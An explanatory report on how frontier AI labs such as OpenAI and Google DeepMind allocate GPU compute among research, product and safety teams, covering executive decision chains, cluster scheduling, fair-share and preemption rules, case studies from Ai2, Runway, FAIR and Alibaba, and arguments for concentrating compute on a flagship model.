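# How frontier AI labs divide GPUs among their research teams

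## What is being divided, and who decides

Frontier AI labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI unit (formerly xAI, now SpaceXAI). They train and run those models on GPUs, chips that carry out many simple calculations at once. Google designs its own equivalent, the TPU. The industry calls computing power "compute" and measures it in chips, chip-hours or the money those hours cost. Every frontier lab wants to run more experiments than its chips allow, so someone has to decide which teams get chips, how many, and for how long.

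Buying more chips has not ended the shortage. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's capacity rose from the equivalent of 386,000 Nvidia H100s (a standard data-centre GPU) at the end of 2024 to 1.7 million a year later. Yet OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman told Kim in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman* (2026) that the company had been short of compute for years, and that its "most intense internal conversations" were about who gets it.

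### The uses that compete

A large model starts with pretraining, in which it learns from a very large body of data. Post-training comes next and shapes the model's skills and behaviour. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. Running the finished model, for paying customers or the lab's own staff, is called inference. At most labs, the largest single share of GPUs goes to the flagship model, the general-purpose one on which the company's products and reputation depend.

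Many teams besides the flagship's need smaller shares of the GPUs. Researchers want experiment compute, which is used to test ideas rather than to train the released model or serve users. Safety researchers need it to study whether models deceive or misbehave and how to prevent it, which often requires running the lab's strongest models. Product teams need compute to adapt models for particular features and test them before launch.

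These demands differ in size, duration and urgency. Pretraining a flagship model needs a large block of connected chips for months. For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, Epoch AI assumed a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days. A small experiment may need a few chips for an afternoon. Customers' requests arrive continuously and can't wait for a training run to finish.

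OpenAI's researchers now hand much of their work to coding agents, which are models running on GPUs, and this use has grown quickly. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson valued it at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers. Inference therefore no longer serves only customers, and a research team can now run short of it too.

### Why experiments take so much

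A lab can't tell from theory alone whether a new training method will work, so it tries the method on a small model first. Training compute is roughly proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the amount of data, so a model a tenth the size, trained on a tenth of the data, needs about a hundredth of the compute.

Some ideas help a small model but do nothing for a big one. In 2026, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, gave this as a reason why researchers need so many chips. The Next Web's *Google has sold so much TPU capacity* quoted him as saying that they have to test ideas "at a big enough scale". Labs therefore test the ideas that survive small trials in larger ones, sometimes called derisking runs, before committing to the final run.

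Suppose a lab tests 100 ideas, each with a hundredth of the compute planned for the final training run, then tests the best ten with a tenth each. Each round uses as much compute as the final run, so the lab has used twice that amount before the final run starts. Real labs also use compute on failed jobs, synthetic data (training material that models generate) and models that are never released to the public.

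The best-known attempt to measure the proportion concerns OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI started from press reports of documents that investors saw in September of that year. These gave $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute. The accounts spread the cost of research compute over "multiple years", which Epoch AI guessed meant two, so it counted $2 billion for 2024. Training and research compute together therefore came to $5 billion for research and development (R&D).

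It then separately estimated the cost of the final runs of the released models. For GPT-4.5, it multiplied the cluster size by the length of the run and a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The geometric midpoints of the input ranges give about $390 million. For the other models, including GPT-4o and the video generator Sora Turbo, it estimated the number of calculations and converted that to dollars. The total for all the models was about $500 million, roughly a tenth of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute and 7% of its total compute spending.

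The estimate of one tenth is uncertain. The documents included a projection for the last quarter of 2024, and the two-year guess matters somewhat, since the share rises to about 12% with only $1 billion of research compute. The range for GPT-4.5 is also wide. But the final runs would have to cost five times the estimate to take up half of the R&D budget, so the finding that they take up a minority of it looks safe.

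Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, applied the same method to two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, whose stock-market filings disclosed their R&D compute spending. Final runs accounted for 22.6% of that spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% in the refined figure for OpenAI. Both companies are far smaller than OpenAI, with R&D compute bills of $141 million and $216 million respectively. MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model whose training cost is very uncertain; without that model, the share falls to about 12%. Denain and Wu also point out that they measured spending, not computation. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of computation than of spending.

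OpenAI's 9.6% is still a figure for 2024, but the balance between research and customers has changed since. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that OpenAI's 2025 compute was split about evenly between R&D and inference, whereas nearly three quarters went to R&D in 2024. The same publication put OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly triple the year before. That implies something like $8 billion for R&D in 2025, more than in 2024 despite the smaller share.

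Final training runs use a small share of R&D compute, so managers must choose among hundreds of projects when they divide the rest. If one big run used nearly all the compute, they would have little to divide.

### The chain of decision at OpenAI

OpenAI has described its process more openly than most. In a 2025 podcast interview, which Business Insider reported, Brockman set out how it worked. The company's top executives split the compute between research and applied products. The chief scientist and the head of research then divide the research share among projects. Below them a small team moves chips around from day to day, taking them from work that is winding down and giving them to work that is starting up. (OpenAI has also used quarterly budgets, with requests for extra capacity in between.)

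Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, described how projects are ranked in Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (December 2025). Every one to two months, he and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, go through a spreadsheet of about 300 projects, try to understand each one, and rank them. The research organisation had about 500 people at the time. Chen said the hardest decisions were telling people that OpenAI could not fund their project for now. He also uses the allocation to show everyone which projects come first.

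When the interviewer suggested that people must do everything in their power to get GPUs from him, Chen agreed and said that staff were "very creative" in making backroom deals for them. The ranking evidently does not fully determine who gets GPUs, though Chen did not say how many staff obtain through these deals or whether he tries to stop them.

Some of the people in these posts have changed since Brockman described the chain. Fidji Simo, who ran the product side as CEO of Applications, went on medical leave in April 2026 and stepped down in July. Brockman took over the ChatGPT product business, and OpenAI did not plan to hire a replacement, according to PYMNTS's *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo’s Departure* (2026), which cites CNBC. Pachocki was still chief scientist in September 2026, according to Constantin's *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running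 research* (2026).

This puts Brockman in the unusual position of being on both the supply side and the demand side of the first decision in the chain, the split of computing power between research and products. *Meet the power broker of the AI age* (Goldman, 2025) described him as the executive in charge of OpenAI's data-centre programme and of a group called Scaling, which has to secure the computing power for both training and serving models. He now also speaks for the products that compete with research for that power. It is unclear whether this has shifted the split towards products.

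A second change affecting the research share came in July 2026, when OpenAI merged its safety and research organisations under a new vice-president (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). Safety teams presumably now argue for chips within the same organisation as other research teams.

### Who has the final say elsewhere

Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, decides how much of the company's chip capacity goes to Google DeepMind, which shares it with Search, YouTube and Google Cloud's customers. In October 2026 he said that DeepMind's frontier research has first claim on capacity even where that limits cloud sales, according to EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens*. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who has run DeepMind day to day since a reorganisation in August 2026, reports directly to Pichai, according to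 Fortune (2026). It is less clear who ranks individual projects inside DeepMind, and this report has no account from Google comparable to Chen's description of his spreadsheet.

Meta Superintelligence Labs likewise belongs to a parent company that owns an enormous number of chips and uses many of them for other things. SpaceX has begun renting part of its capacity to outside customers, including Anthropic and Google, so someone there has to weigh its own researchers' needs against those of paying customers. Anthropic has no parent company to bargain with, and it rents nearly all its hardware. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts its spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI has estimated how much compute each of these labs uses, but its estimates don't cover who divides it.

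| Lab | Compute in use, December 2025, in H100 equivalents (90% interval) | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) | Top executives split research from products; the chief scientist and research head divide the research share |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55 million) | Alphabet's leadership sets the lab's share; division inside the lab unclear |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72 million) | Not established |
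| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64 million) | The parent company sets the lab's share; division inside the lab not established |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70 million) | Not established |

The intervals for DeepMind and Meta are especially wide because Epoch AI could not tell how much of the parent company's chips go to the lab. Outsiders have trouble estimating even the lab's share at those companies, let alone what one team gets.

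### What kind of evidence this is

Most of what outsiders know about allocation comes from people with a stake in it. Executives understand the process best, and outsiders can describe OpenAI's in detail only because Brockman and Chen have talked about it. But the two describe how they intend the process to work, and they have other aims when they talk. Brockman's job includes persuading partners and investors to pay for more data centres, and it helps him to say that compute is always short. Chen told Core Memory that more compute goes to exploration than to training "the actual artifact", which would appeal to a researcher choosing between two labs. The interview had opened with Meta's attempts to hire his staff. Epoch AI's figures point the same way as Chen's claim, which is a good reason to believe him, but few similar statements can be checked against outside figures.

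Official statements tend to be too general to test. In The Star's *Google’s own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026), Google described a "rigorous, ongoing process" that directs compute to its most important priorities, a description that would fit almost any division of chips.

Anonymous staff describe a less orderly process. According to The Decoder in 2026, one source told CNBC that Google allocates capacity years ahead among research, products and cloud customers, but that priorities can shift with little notice. This is consistent with Google's own statement, but a single employee sees only part of the company, and people who lost a dispute over chips have more reason to talk to reporters. News outlets also repeat one another, so several articles about frustrated researchers may rest on the same few conversations.

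Researchers who have left can speak under their own names and often in more detail. They also have to explain why they left, and a lack of compute is an easier reason to give in public than a quarrel with a manager or a better offer. Some now work for a competitor or are raising money for their own company. Their knowledge also goes out of date quickly because people and priorities change often.

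Outside analysts mostly infer how a lab allocates compute from how well its models perform. In August 2026 the chip research firm SemiAnalysis declared that DeepMind was no longer a frontier lab, and blamed "poor compute allocation" along with departures from its reinforcement learning teams. This explanation may be right, but it needs evidence about the allocation itself, because disappointing models will make a lab's allocation look poor whatever the real cause.

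Financial documents are the most reliable source, especially the stock-market filings that Denain and Wu used, because a company takes a legal risk if it misstates its spending there. These documents cover only the company as a whole, so they can show how much MiniMax spent on R&D compute in a year but not how it divided that compute among its teams.

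## How a shared cluster is rationed

When a lab's leaders give a team a fifth of the research compute, an engineer enters that share in the scheduler, the program that queues jobs and assigns them to machines. The share is usually set as a quota, an amount of compute the team can count on. Researchers may submit thousands of jobs a day, and nobody reviews most of them individually. The scheduler chooses which ones to run using rules that engineers wrote in advance. Two labs with the same quotas can give their teams quite different amounts of compute, because a team's total also depends on who may use idle chips and how quickly the team with the quota for them can reclaim them.

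### From a quota to a running job

A researcher submits a job by naming the program to run, the GPUs it needs and the project whose quota should cover it. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik et al., 2024), from Meta's research lab FAIR, is one of the fuller published accounts of what happens next. It covers 11 months on two clusters, one with 16,000 Nvidia A100 GPUs and the other with 8,000. Each group of users had a GPU limit that depended on its project's allocation. Researchers submitted about 7,200 jobs a day to the larger cluster and 4,400 to the smaller one.

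The scheduler ranks waiting jobs by a priority score. At FAIR, the score depended on the project's allocation and the time the job had waited, among other things. The University of Chicago's *Job Scheduling & Priority Policy* describes a similar score for an academic cluster. The most important factor there is the group's recent usage compared with its share, followed by the job's service tier and then its waiting time. Small jobs also get a slight boost.

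A training job needs all its chips at the same moment, so even the first job in the queue can't start on 500 chips if it asked for 512. The chips exchange results constantly during training, and if one is missing the rest have to wait. Engineers call this rule gang scheduling, and *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues, 2025) describes the same rule for Google's internal TPUs.

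Often the chips must also be close together. *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports how many 128-GPU jobs would fit into the idle parts of a shared cluster at Alibaba. Eight would fit on A100s if the chips could be anywhere, but none would fit if each job had to sit under a single network switch. Engineers can move running jobs to open up larger gaps, but calculating the best set of moves took about five minutes for 25 machines and two days for 100, so Alibaba uses a faster approximate method.

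A team may have unused quota and still be unable to start its job. NVIDIA's documentation for its Run:ai scheduler lists several reasons, including free GPUs scattered across different machines, broken machines, and administrators assigning more GPU quota than the cluster can supply.

When there is no room for a high-priority job, the scheduler can preempt a lower-priority one, stopping it and reassigning its GPUs. The stopped job returns to the queue and later resumes from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of its state. FAIR allowed preemption only after a job had run for two hours, so that even the lowest-priority work made some progress. It also ended every job after seven days, so longer training runs had to be split into consecutive jobs.

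Some schedulers let users choose how much interruption to accept. *Singularity* (2022) describes a Microsoft system of the same name with three tiers. The system guaranteed top-tier jobs 95% of the speed they would have had on dedicated GPUs and almost never preempted them. It guaranteed middle-tier jobs 70%. Bottom-tier jobs had no guarantee and were likely to be interrupted often.

### Three teams and 1,000 GPUs

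Suppose a cluster has 1,000 GPUs, and the lab's leaders budget 50% for Team A, 30% for Team B and 20% for Team C. When all three teams are busy, they hold 500, 300 and 200 GPUs. Then Team C finishes a round of experiments and spends a week studying the results, with nothing to run.

A scheduler that allows borrowing now lends the 200 idle GPUs to the other two teams for the week, whereas fixed partitions would leave them unused. If it divides them in proportion to the two teams' quotas, 5 to 3, Team A gets another 125 and Team B another 75, for totals of 625 and 375. Borrowed GPUs may come with restrictions. Under NVIDIA's rules, for example, only preemptible jobs may run on GPUs beyond a team's quota. Team A would sensibly keep its long training run on its own 500 GPUs and run short experiments on the 125 it borrowed.

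A week later Team C submits a job that needs 200 GPUs. Teams A and B are over quota by exactly that number, so the scheduler has to stop some of their jobs. According to *No Idle GPUs* (Kafonek and Dorsey, 2026), Runway, a company that trains video-generation models, stops the lowest-priority jobs first and, among jobs of equal priority, those that have run for the shortest time. Alibaba's scheduler aims to waste as little work as possible, which it measures by multiplying the number of GPUs a job is using by the time since its last checkpoint. A job on 8 GPUs that last saved its state 50 minutes ago would lose 400 GPU-minutes, while one on 16 GPUs that saved 10 minutes ago would lose 160, so stopping the larger job wastes less work.

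Team C then has a short wait while the stopped jobs shut down cleanly. Its job can't start until all 200 GPUs are free, so the first to come free sit idle until the last one does. Runway reports gaps of 20 to 30 minutes between the start of preemption and the start of the owner's job. Alibaba's evictions take 13 seconds on average, with a hard limit of 60, but these times cover only stopping a job on one machine.

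If the borrowers save their work every hour, each stopped job loses half an hour of work on average, or 100 GPU-hours across 200 GPUs. A 25-minute handover wastes at most another 83 GPU-hours. Teams A and B gained 33,600 GPU-hours from Team C's idle week, so the losses were about half a per cent of the gain. On the same assumptions, lending is worthwhile unless the owner is away for less than about an hour.

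### How past use changes the order

When Team C returns, it may feel owed something for the week in which others used its chips. It will get something only if the scheduler records past use. Fair-share scheduling does this, and orders waiting jobs so that each team's use over time approaches its assigned share.

If all three teams now have more jobs than they can run, each team's oldest waiting job is next in its queue, and the scheduler compares the past week's use with the budget.

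| Team | Budget | GPUs held last week | Use divided by budget | Oldest job has waited | Place by arrival | Place by fair share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 625 | 1.25 | 9 hours | 1st | 2nd |
| B | 300 | 375 | 1.25 | 6 hours | 2nd | 3rd |
| C | 200 | 0 | 0 | 1 hour | 3rd | 1st |

Team C's job goes first even though it arrived last. Teams A and B borrowed in proportion to their budgets, so they tie, and waiting time decides which goes next. If Team A had borrowed all 200 idle chips and Team B none, their ratios would have been 1.4 and 1, and the order would have been C, B, A, the reverse of the order of arrival.

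The scheduler can be set to correct the imbalance more or less strongly. A simple rule is to give each team a temporary share equal to its budget plus *k* times its budget minus its recent use, or budget + *k* × (budget − recent use). A higher *k* makes the correction stronger. With *k* = 1, Team A's share becomes 50 + (50 − 62.5) = 37.5%, Team B's 22.5% and Team C's 40%. If the teams held 375, 225 and 400 GPUs for a week, each team's average over the two weeks would equal its budget. With *k* = 0.5, Team C would get 30% and catch up more slowly.

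Not every lab would want to compensate Team C in full. Teams A and B used chips that nobody else wanted, and if doing so reduced their share later, they might leave such chips idle next time. NVIDIA's *Ensuring Balanced GPU Allocation in Kubernetes Clusters with Time-Based Fairshare* describes a compromise. The scheduler fills guaranteed quotas first, regardless of past use, and considers past use only when dividing what is left over. In the example the quotas add up to the whole cluster, so Team C would get its 200 GPUs back and no more. Its quiet week would help it only the next time another team left chips idle.

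NVIDIA also measures a team's use as a share of the whole cluster's capacity rather than as a share of what all teams used. If Team A is the only team running jobs and uses 400 of the 1,000 GPUs, its use counts as 40%, which is below its budget, rather than 100%.

A record of past use matters most for teams that rarely run jobs but then need many GPUs at once. NVIDIA simulated a cluster of 100 GPUs in which a language-model team is guaranteed 30, a vision team is guaranteed 20, and the two share the other 50 equally. The language-model team uses 10 of its GPUs to serve customers, then submits a job that needs 60, made up of the other 20 from its quota and 40 from the shared pool. Its equal share of the pool is only 25, and the vision team always has small jobs ready to take any free GPUs, so without a record of past use the large job waits indefinitely. If the scheduler keeps a record, the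 vision team's heavy use over the past week lowers its claim on the pool until the large job can run. NVIDIA sells this scheduler and chose an example that suits it, but the same logic applies to any cluster with plenty of small jobs.

### Who bears the interruptions

According to FAIR's figures, interruptions fell very unevenly across its jobs. More than 90% of jobs needed less than one eight-GPU server, and together they used less than a tenth of the GPU time. On the larger cluster, jobs with at least 256 GPUs used 66% of the GPU time. Large jobs tended to have high priority and small ones the lowest, so the scheduler usually stopped small jobs to make room for large ones. About 10% of all jobs on the larger cluster ended in preemption.

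Large jobs also fail more often, since one broken part can halt the whole job. Kokolis and colleagues found that a job on 1,024 GPUs ran for an average of 7.9 hours between failures, against nearly 48 days for a job on eight. After each failure, the scheduler put the job back in the queue at high priority, and it could push out smaller jobs again. One 1,024-GPU job failed and restarted 35 times, causing 548 preemptions. Preemptions of small jobs after such failures accounted for 16% of all the computing lost to hardware failures on the larger cluster. A researcher with a modest quota and a low priority may therefore get less usable compute than the quota suggests, even if no manager decided to reduce it.

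Wongpanich and colleagues say that Google may deliberately keep some machines underused so that higher-priority jobs can start more easily. They also found that the share of jobs needing the largest number of TPUs grew over one year, which makes it harder to find large enough blocks of free TPUs.

Leaving some chips idle shortens a cluster's queues. Runway's *Borrowing the Night* gives the standard result from queueing theory that waiting time grows in proportion to 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the fraction of capacity in use. Going from 90% to 95% full gets about 6% more work out of the same chips but doubles the wait, because the factor rises from 10 to 20. FAIR's clusters averaged 83% and 85%, where the factor is roughly six or seven. The formula assumes that jobs arrive at random, but they bunch up before conference deadlines, so real queues can be worse.

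### How Ai2's rules broke down

The rules so far rely on researchers describing their jobs honestly, but the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle that releases open models, found that its researchers did not. Its October 2026 paper, *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters*, describes thousands of Nvidia H100, B200 and B300 GPUs, in clusters of 88 to 1,024, that serve about 150 researchers. At any moment, those researchers are requesting two to three times as many GPUs as are available.

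Ai2's old scheduler worked by priority. Researchers could protect jobs from preemption, but each team could protect only a limited number of GPUs at once. Beyond that limit, they could use idle GPUs only for jobs that the scheduler could stop. In principle, this is close to the arrangement in the 1,000-GPU example.

Researchers began to hold GPUs with jobs that did nothing, so that they could connect to them whenever they needed to. Ai2 calls this squatting. Someone fixing a bug tests one change after another and needs a GPU within seconds each time, and the queue was far too slow for that.

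Priority labels also stopped being useful. Any researcher could label a job HIGH, and a job with a lower label might never run, so more and more people chose HIGH until every scheduled job had that label and the lower levels got no GPU time. Protected jobs made it harder to repair machines. The engineers on call could not simply move these jobs elsewhere, so they spent most of their time on support requests negotiating with owners over when the jobs could be shut down.

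Ai2 first tried to control more tightly how researchers set priorities. When that failed, it gave important projects exclusive blocks of GPUs. A team with its own block had no need to hoard GPUs or exaggerate its priority. But teams spent weeks at a time preparing data or studying results, and their blocks sat idle while other teams waited for GPUs.

The engineers then began giving each team a share of GPU time instead of particular GPUs. In the 1,000-GPU cluster, Team C's 20% comes to 134,400 GPU-hours over four weeks. The team can use 200 GPUs for the whole period, as it could with a fixed block, or 400 GPUs for two weeks and none for the other two, which a fixed block would not allow.

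Leaders budget GPU time among research efforts by expected impact, and managers divide their share among the projects and people below them. Ai2 reasons that nobody can forecast how much compute a research project will need, because that depends on how its experiments turn out, but leaders can debate in advance how important the project is. The scheduler uses their decision to rank jobs as they arrive.

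The new system combines these budgets with fair-share scheduling and what Ai2 calls a time-slicing contract. Time-slicing generally means that a job holds its chips for a set period, after which the scheduler may give them to another job. Ai2 presents the system as a way to shorten waits while keeping the GPUs busy, and says that arguments about who deserves GPU time have moved from daily operations to the budget process. Ai2 published its account soon after the change, so its claims about the new system rest on less experience than its description of the old system's problems.

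### Reserved quotas and a shared queue at Runway

Runway faced the same choice between idle blocks of GPUs and unrestricted competition for them, but solved it differently. In April 2026, two of its engineers, Kafonek and Dorsey, described a cluster where some teams run pretraining for weeks, others serve customers, and others run short experiments. Important teams and projects have reserved queues, each with a fixed number of GPUs. Everyone can also submit jobs to a default queue, which has few GPUs of its own but can borrow any that the reserved queues leave idle.

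In one example, Team A has 80 GPUs and uses 64, Team B has 40 and uses 24, and Team C has 32 and uses none. The default queue can borrow the three teams' 64 idle GPUs. Without lending, 58% of the reserved GPUs would be in use.

A team can't borrow GPUs through its reserved queue. To use more than its quota, it has to send the extra work through the default queue, where the scheduler may stop it. Under Ai2's old system, researchers instead chose whether each job could be preempted. Runway also keeps a separate queue for interactive development, so an engineer fixing a bug doesn't compete with training runs. This removes the reason Ai2's researchers had for squatting, and it seems easier than policing empty jobs.

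Kafonek and Dorsey report that utilisation rose by more than 20 percentage points. A gain of that size is plausible, since reserved blocks can leave a lot of capacity idle, as in their own example. But they don't give the level before or after, and "utilisation" can mean two things. Ai2 distinguishes occupancy, the fraction of time a GPU has a job assigned to it, from utilisation, how much of the GPU's capacity the job uses. A squatter's GPU has a job assigned all the time but uses little of its capacity. Lending idle chips raises occupancy, but it raises useful work only to the extent that the borrowers' jobs are worth running.

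Changes to reserved quotas also take effect slowly. If Runway cuts a team's quota, its scheduler generally leaves the team's running jobs alone and applies the new quota as more jobs arrive. A team in the middle of a pretraining run of several weeks could keep its chips well after executives had reassigned them. FAIR's limit of seven days per job would shorten that delay but would require more restarts.

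### Why teams overstate their needs

The trouble at Ai2 stems from a problem that better software can't remove. A research team usually knows more than its managers do about how promising its next experiment is and how long it can wait, but the managers, or a scheduler following their rules, decide who gets the chips. If a team can get more chips by calling its work urgent, and faces no penalty for doing so, it will. Once every team does this, the label no longer helps managers identify urgent work, and the teams that were honest at first have lost chips to the others.

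Users can still game a system that measures their behaviour instead of asking what they need. Ai2 repeats a story from a 2011 paper by Ghodsi and colleagues about a search company that gave users dedicated machines for their jobs only if they could guarantee high utilisation. The users added infinite loops to their code to keep the machines busy.

Charging for priority works better, at least where users feel the cost. Alibaba's shared cluster serves 81 departments, which rent their compute. High-priority jobs cost more and are safe from preemption, while low-priority jobs are cheaper but may be preempted. Li and colleagues found that 98.6% of offline inference jobs, such as evaluating a model or generating data overnight, ran at low priority. Users gave up protection for this work, which could wait, but paid for it on 94.1% of training jobs and 99.6% of interactive development jobs. At Ai2,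 where priority labels were free, every job was labeled HIGH.

Even so, the departments reserved more than they needed, to leave room for busy hours, breakdowns and special events. Li and colleagues call this "defensive reservation". Alibaba responded with rebates. A user can mark a high-priority job as on standby for a certain period, during which the scheduler lends the job's GPUs to low-priority jobs and the user gets money back. Low-priority jobs used about 90% of the hours released this way. High-priority jobs alone occupied 68% of the cluster's GPUs, and low-priority jobs brought the total to 93%, though not all of that increase came from standby capacity. These figures again measure occupancy, and the median online inference job kept only 6% of its GPUs' computing units busy.

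Research teams at a lab don't have revenue to spend, so a price in dollars means less to them. Google Brain, which later became part of Google DeepMind, once created an internal market in chips for its researchers. A time budget like Ai2's has some of the same effects without trading. A team with a fixed number of GPU-hours can't get more by calling all its jobs urgent, so it has a reason to use its hours on its best experiments.

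The exaggeration then tends to move to the meeting where leaders set the budgets. A team that wants a larger share next quarter will describe its project as hopefully as it can, and a team that expects managers to look at past use will use its whole allocation. Budgets still help, because leaders make a few large decisions with time to ask questions, rather than thousands of small ones in a hurry. But when OpenAI's research leaders rank projects, they must judge claims from people who know more than they do. Some of the backroom deals that Mark Chen described may correct the leaders' mistakes, since two teams that swap chips each know what the chips are worth to them. Other deals will favour whoever has friends with spare capacity.

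### What is known about the frontier labs

Ai2 and Runway are far smaller than the frontier labs. Ai2 has thousands of GPUs, while OpenAI has the equivalent of more than a million H100s. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI have published no comparable account of their schedulers. Google's account explains how its scheduling system works but not which teams' jobs get high priority. FAIR's account is from 2024, before Meta set up Superintelligence Labs, and covers a research organisation with 24,000 older GPUs.

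The Chinese developer DeepSeek is a partial exception. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024) describes the company's cluster of 10,000 A100s, on which jobs take turns using the GPUs. The platform interrupts and reloads jobs according to demand, so researchers have to write programs that can save their state and resume. It interrupts jobs more readily than the systems at FAIR or Runway, where a job within its quota normally keeps its GPUs.

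Size probably changes some of the details. Alibaba's data exclude the pretraining of its largest models, which Li and colleagues say typically runs on dedicated clusters with the newest hardware. If frontier labs do the same, the flagship's main run never enters the shared queue. Final training runs use only a minority of R&D compute, so the rules in this section would still apply to most of it. The flagship team would also hold the kind of exclusive block that Ai2 gave up, and other researchers could use its chips between runs only if someone arranged to lend them.

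## The case for putting the flagship model first

Supporters of central direction want a lab's leaders to decide first how many GPUs the flagship model needs, including those for the experiments that prepare for it, and then divide the rest. David Luan has made this case more bluntly than most. He ran engineering at OpenAI while it was building GPT-3, the 2020 language model that led to ChatGPT, and later headed Google's work on large language models. In a 2024 interview on the Latent Space podcast, *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, he explained how OpenAI, the smaller company, built such a model before Google did.

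Google had plenty of chips and employed the inventors of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. One of them, Noam Shazeer, was already talking about a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns). But Google Brain gave its researchers credits to buy chips at prices that changed with demand, so anyone who wanted to run a very large job had to persuade 19 or 20 colleagues to stop working. Luan thinks Google should have given Shazeer half of its TPUs, and that if it had, "they would have destroyed us".

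### Why one large run beats several small ones

Suppose twenty researchers have equal shares of a cluster. A run that needs the whole cluster for three months would take one researcher five years, and the model would be out of date long before it was finished. In three months, the researcher could instead train a model about 22% of the size on about 22% of the data. Twenty of these smaller models can't replace the large one, because they will all have learned much the same things.

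Splitting compute between even two frontier projects may leave each with too little. In *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports Demis Hassabis saying that Google "didn't have enough compute" for two. Hassabis was defending a merger that had put him in charge of both labs, but there is reason to believe him, since two projects sharing a fixed supply of compute each get less than a single project would.

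This argument applies to only part of a lab's compute, though. Final training runs accounted for only about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute in 2024, and a lab can split most experiments among teams without ruining them. Leaders who also want to direct the experiments need other reasons.

Jeff Dean, who co-founded Google Brain and was Google's chief scientist until August 2026, complained of duplicated work. In early 2026, he told Latent Space that he had written a one-page memo saying Google was "being stupid by fragmenting our resources". Researchers at Brain and elsewhere in Google Research were building language models and, separately, models that handled images as well as text. DeepMind had its own projects of both kinds. Each project had some of the compute and some of the best people, and Dean proposed combining them all to train a single model, which became Gemini.

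Dean said he would "somewhat agree" when the interviewer put Luan's account of the credit market to him. His partial agreement is stronger evidence than Luan's account, in which Luan's side wins, because Dean was criticising an organisation he had helped to build. Still, duplication isn't always wasteful, because two teams working on the same problem may try different methods, and one may fail.

A single strong model can also serve every product. Sundar Pichai has said that leaders make sure DeepMind can build cutting-edge models "because it's a foundation for everything we do", according to a Bloomberg report that The Star republished. Improving Gemini can improve Search, YouTube and the chatbot at once, while a specialised model helps only the product it was built for.

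Dean expects general models to beat specialised ones in most cases. His example is the International Mathematical Olympiad, which Google first entered with specialised systems, including one just for geometry. The next year it used a single model, roughly the one it offers customers, with somewhat more compute for each answer.

He also said that Google would like to train Gemini on data from 200 more languages, but that this data would displace other material and make the model worse at something else. Teams that share one model therefore still compete, both for chips and for space in the training data, and someone has to settle both kinds of dispute.

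The last argument is that a lab may lose the customers whose payments fund its research if it falls behind. Andrew Dai, a researcher who left Google to found a startup, told Bloomberg that top labs feel they must build the best coding model because "ultimately no one wants to be second to AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that performs as well as people.

SemiAnalysis cited Gemini as an example of a lab's model losing ground in the market. Growth in outside developers' use of it slowed from 60% in the first quarter of 2026 to 38% in the second, as rivals pulled ahead. But use rose by 6 billion tokens (fragments of text) a minute in both quarters, from 10 billion to 16 billion and then to 22 billion, which doesn't suggest that customers were leaving.

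Google can also withstand being behind for longer than its rivals can. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, said that having the best model is "pretty existential" for OpenAI and Anthropic, while Google could do very well without it because it also has chips, a cloud business and popular applications (Nolan, 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*). The argument from revenue is therefore stronger for labs that sell little besides their models.

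### How Google concentrated its compute

Google had two AI labs, Brain and DeepMind, until April 2023. Researchers at Brain chose their own projects with little supervision, while DeepMind, in London, had a more top-down structure. Pichai merged the two under Hassabis. In a message to staff, he promised "one focused team, backed by the computational resources of Google" (Pichai and Hassabis, *Google DeepMind*).

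A year later Hassabis said that the merger was partly a response to the number of people and amount of compute that projects such as Gemini required. He told Kantrowitz (2024), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis's Q&A With Big Technology on AI*, that AI was now ready for products and needed a different set-up from the more exploratory work of five or ten years earlier. On this view, a lab should spread its compute widely until someone finds what works, then concentrate it there. The argument is weakest in assuming that the exploring is mostly over. Dean himself said in July 2024 that larger models would bring progress for a couple more generations, but that the field would eventually need "some additional algorithmic breakthroughs".

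The merger left some teams outside DeepMind that also trained large models. In April 2024 Pichai moved them into DeepMind, "concentrating compute-intensive model building in one place", as he wrote to staff (Pichai, *Building for our AI future*). Other parts of Google would now get the models for their products from DeepMind. Google Research, where those teams had worked, kept a separate mandate for algorithms, computing systems and applied science. Pichai added that Google had also unified its machine-learning infrastructure, partly to allow "smarter compute allocation". Dean described a similar aim that July, telling an audience that Google could "pool the compute" for one large effort (Goldman, 2024, *Google chief scientist Jeff Dean*).

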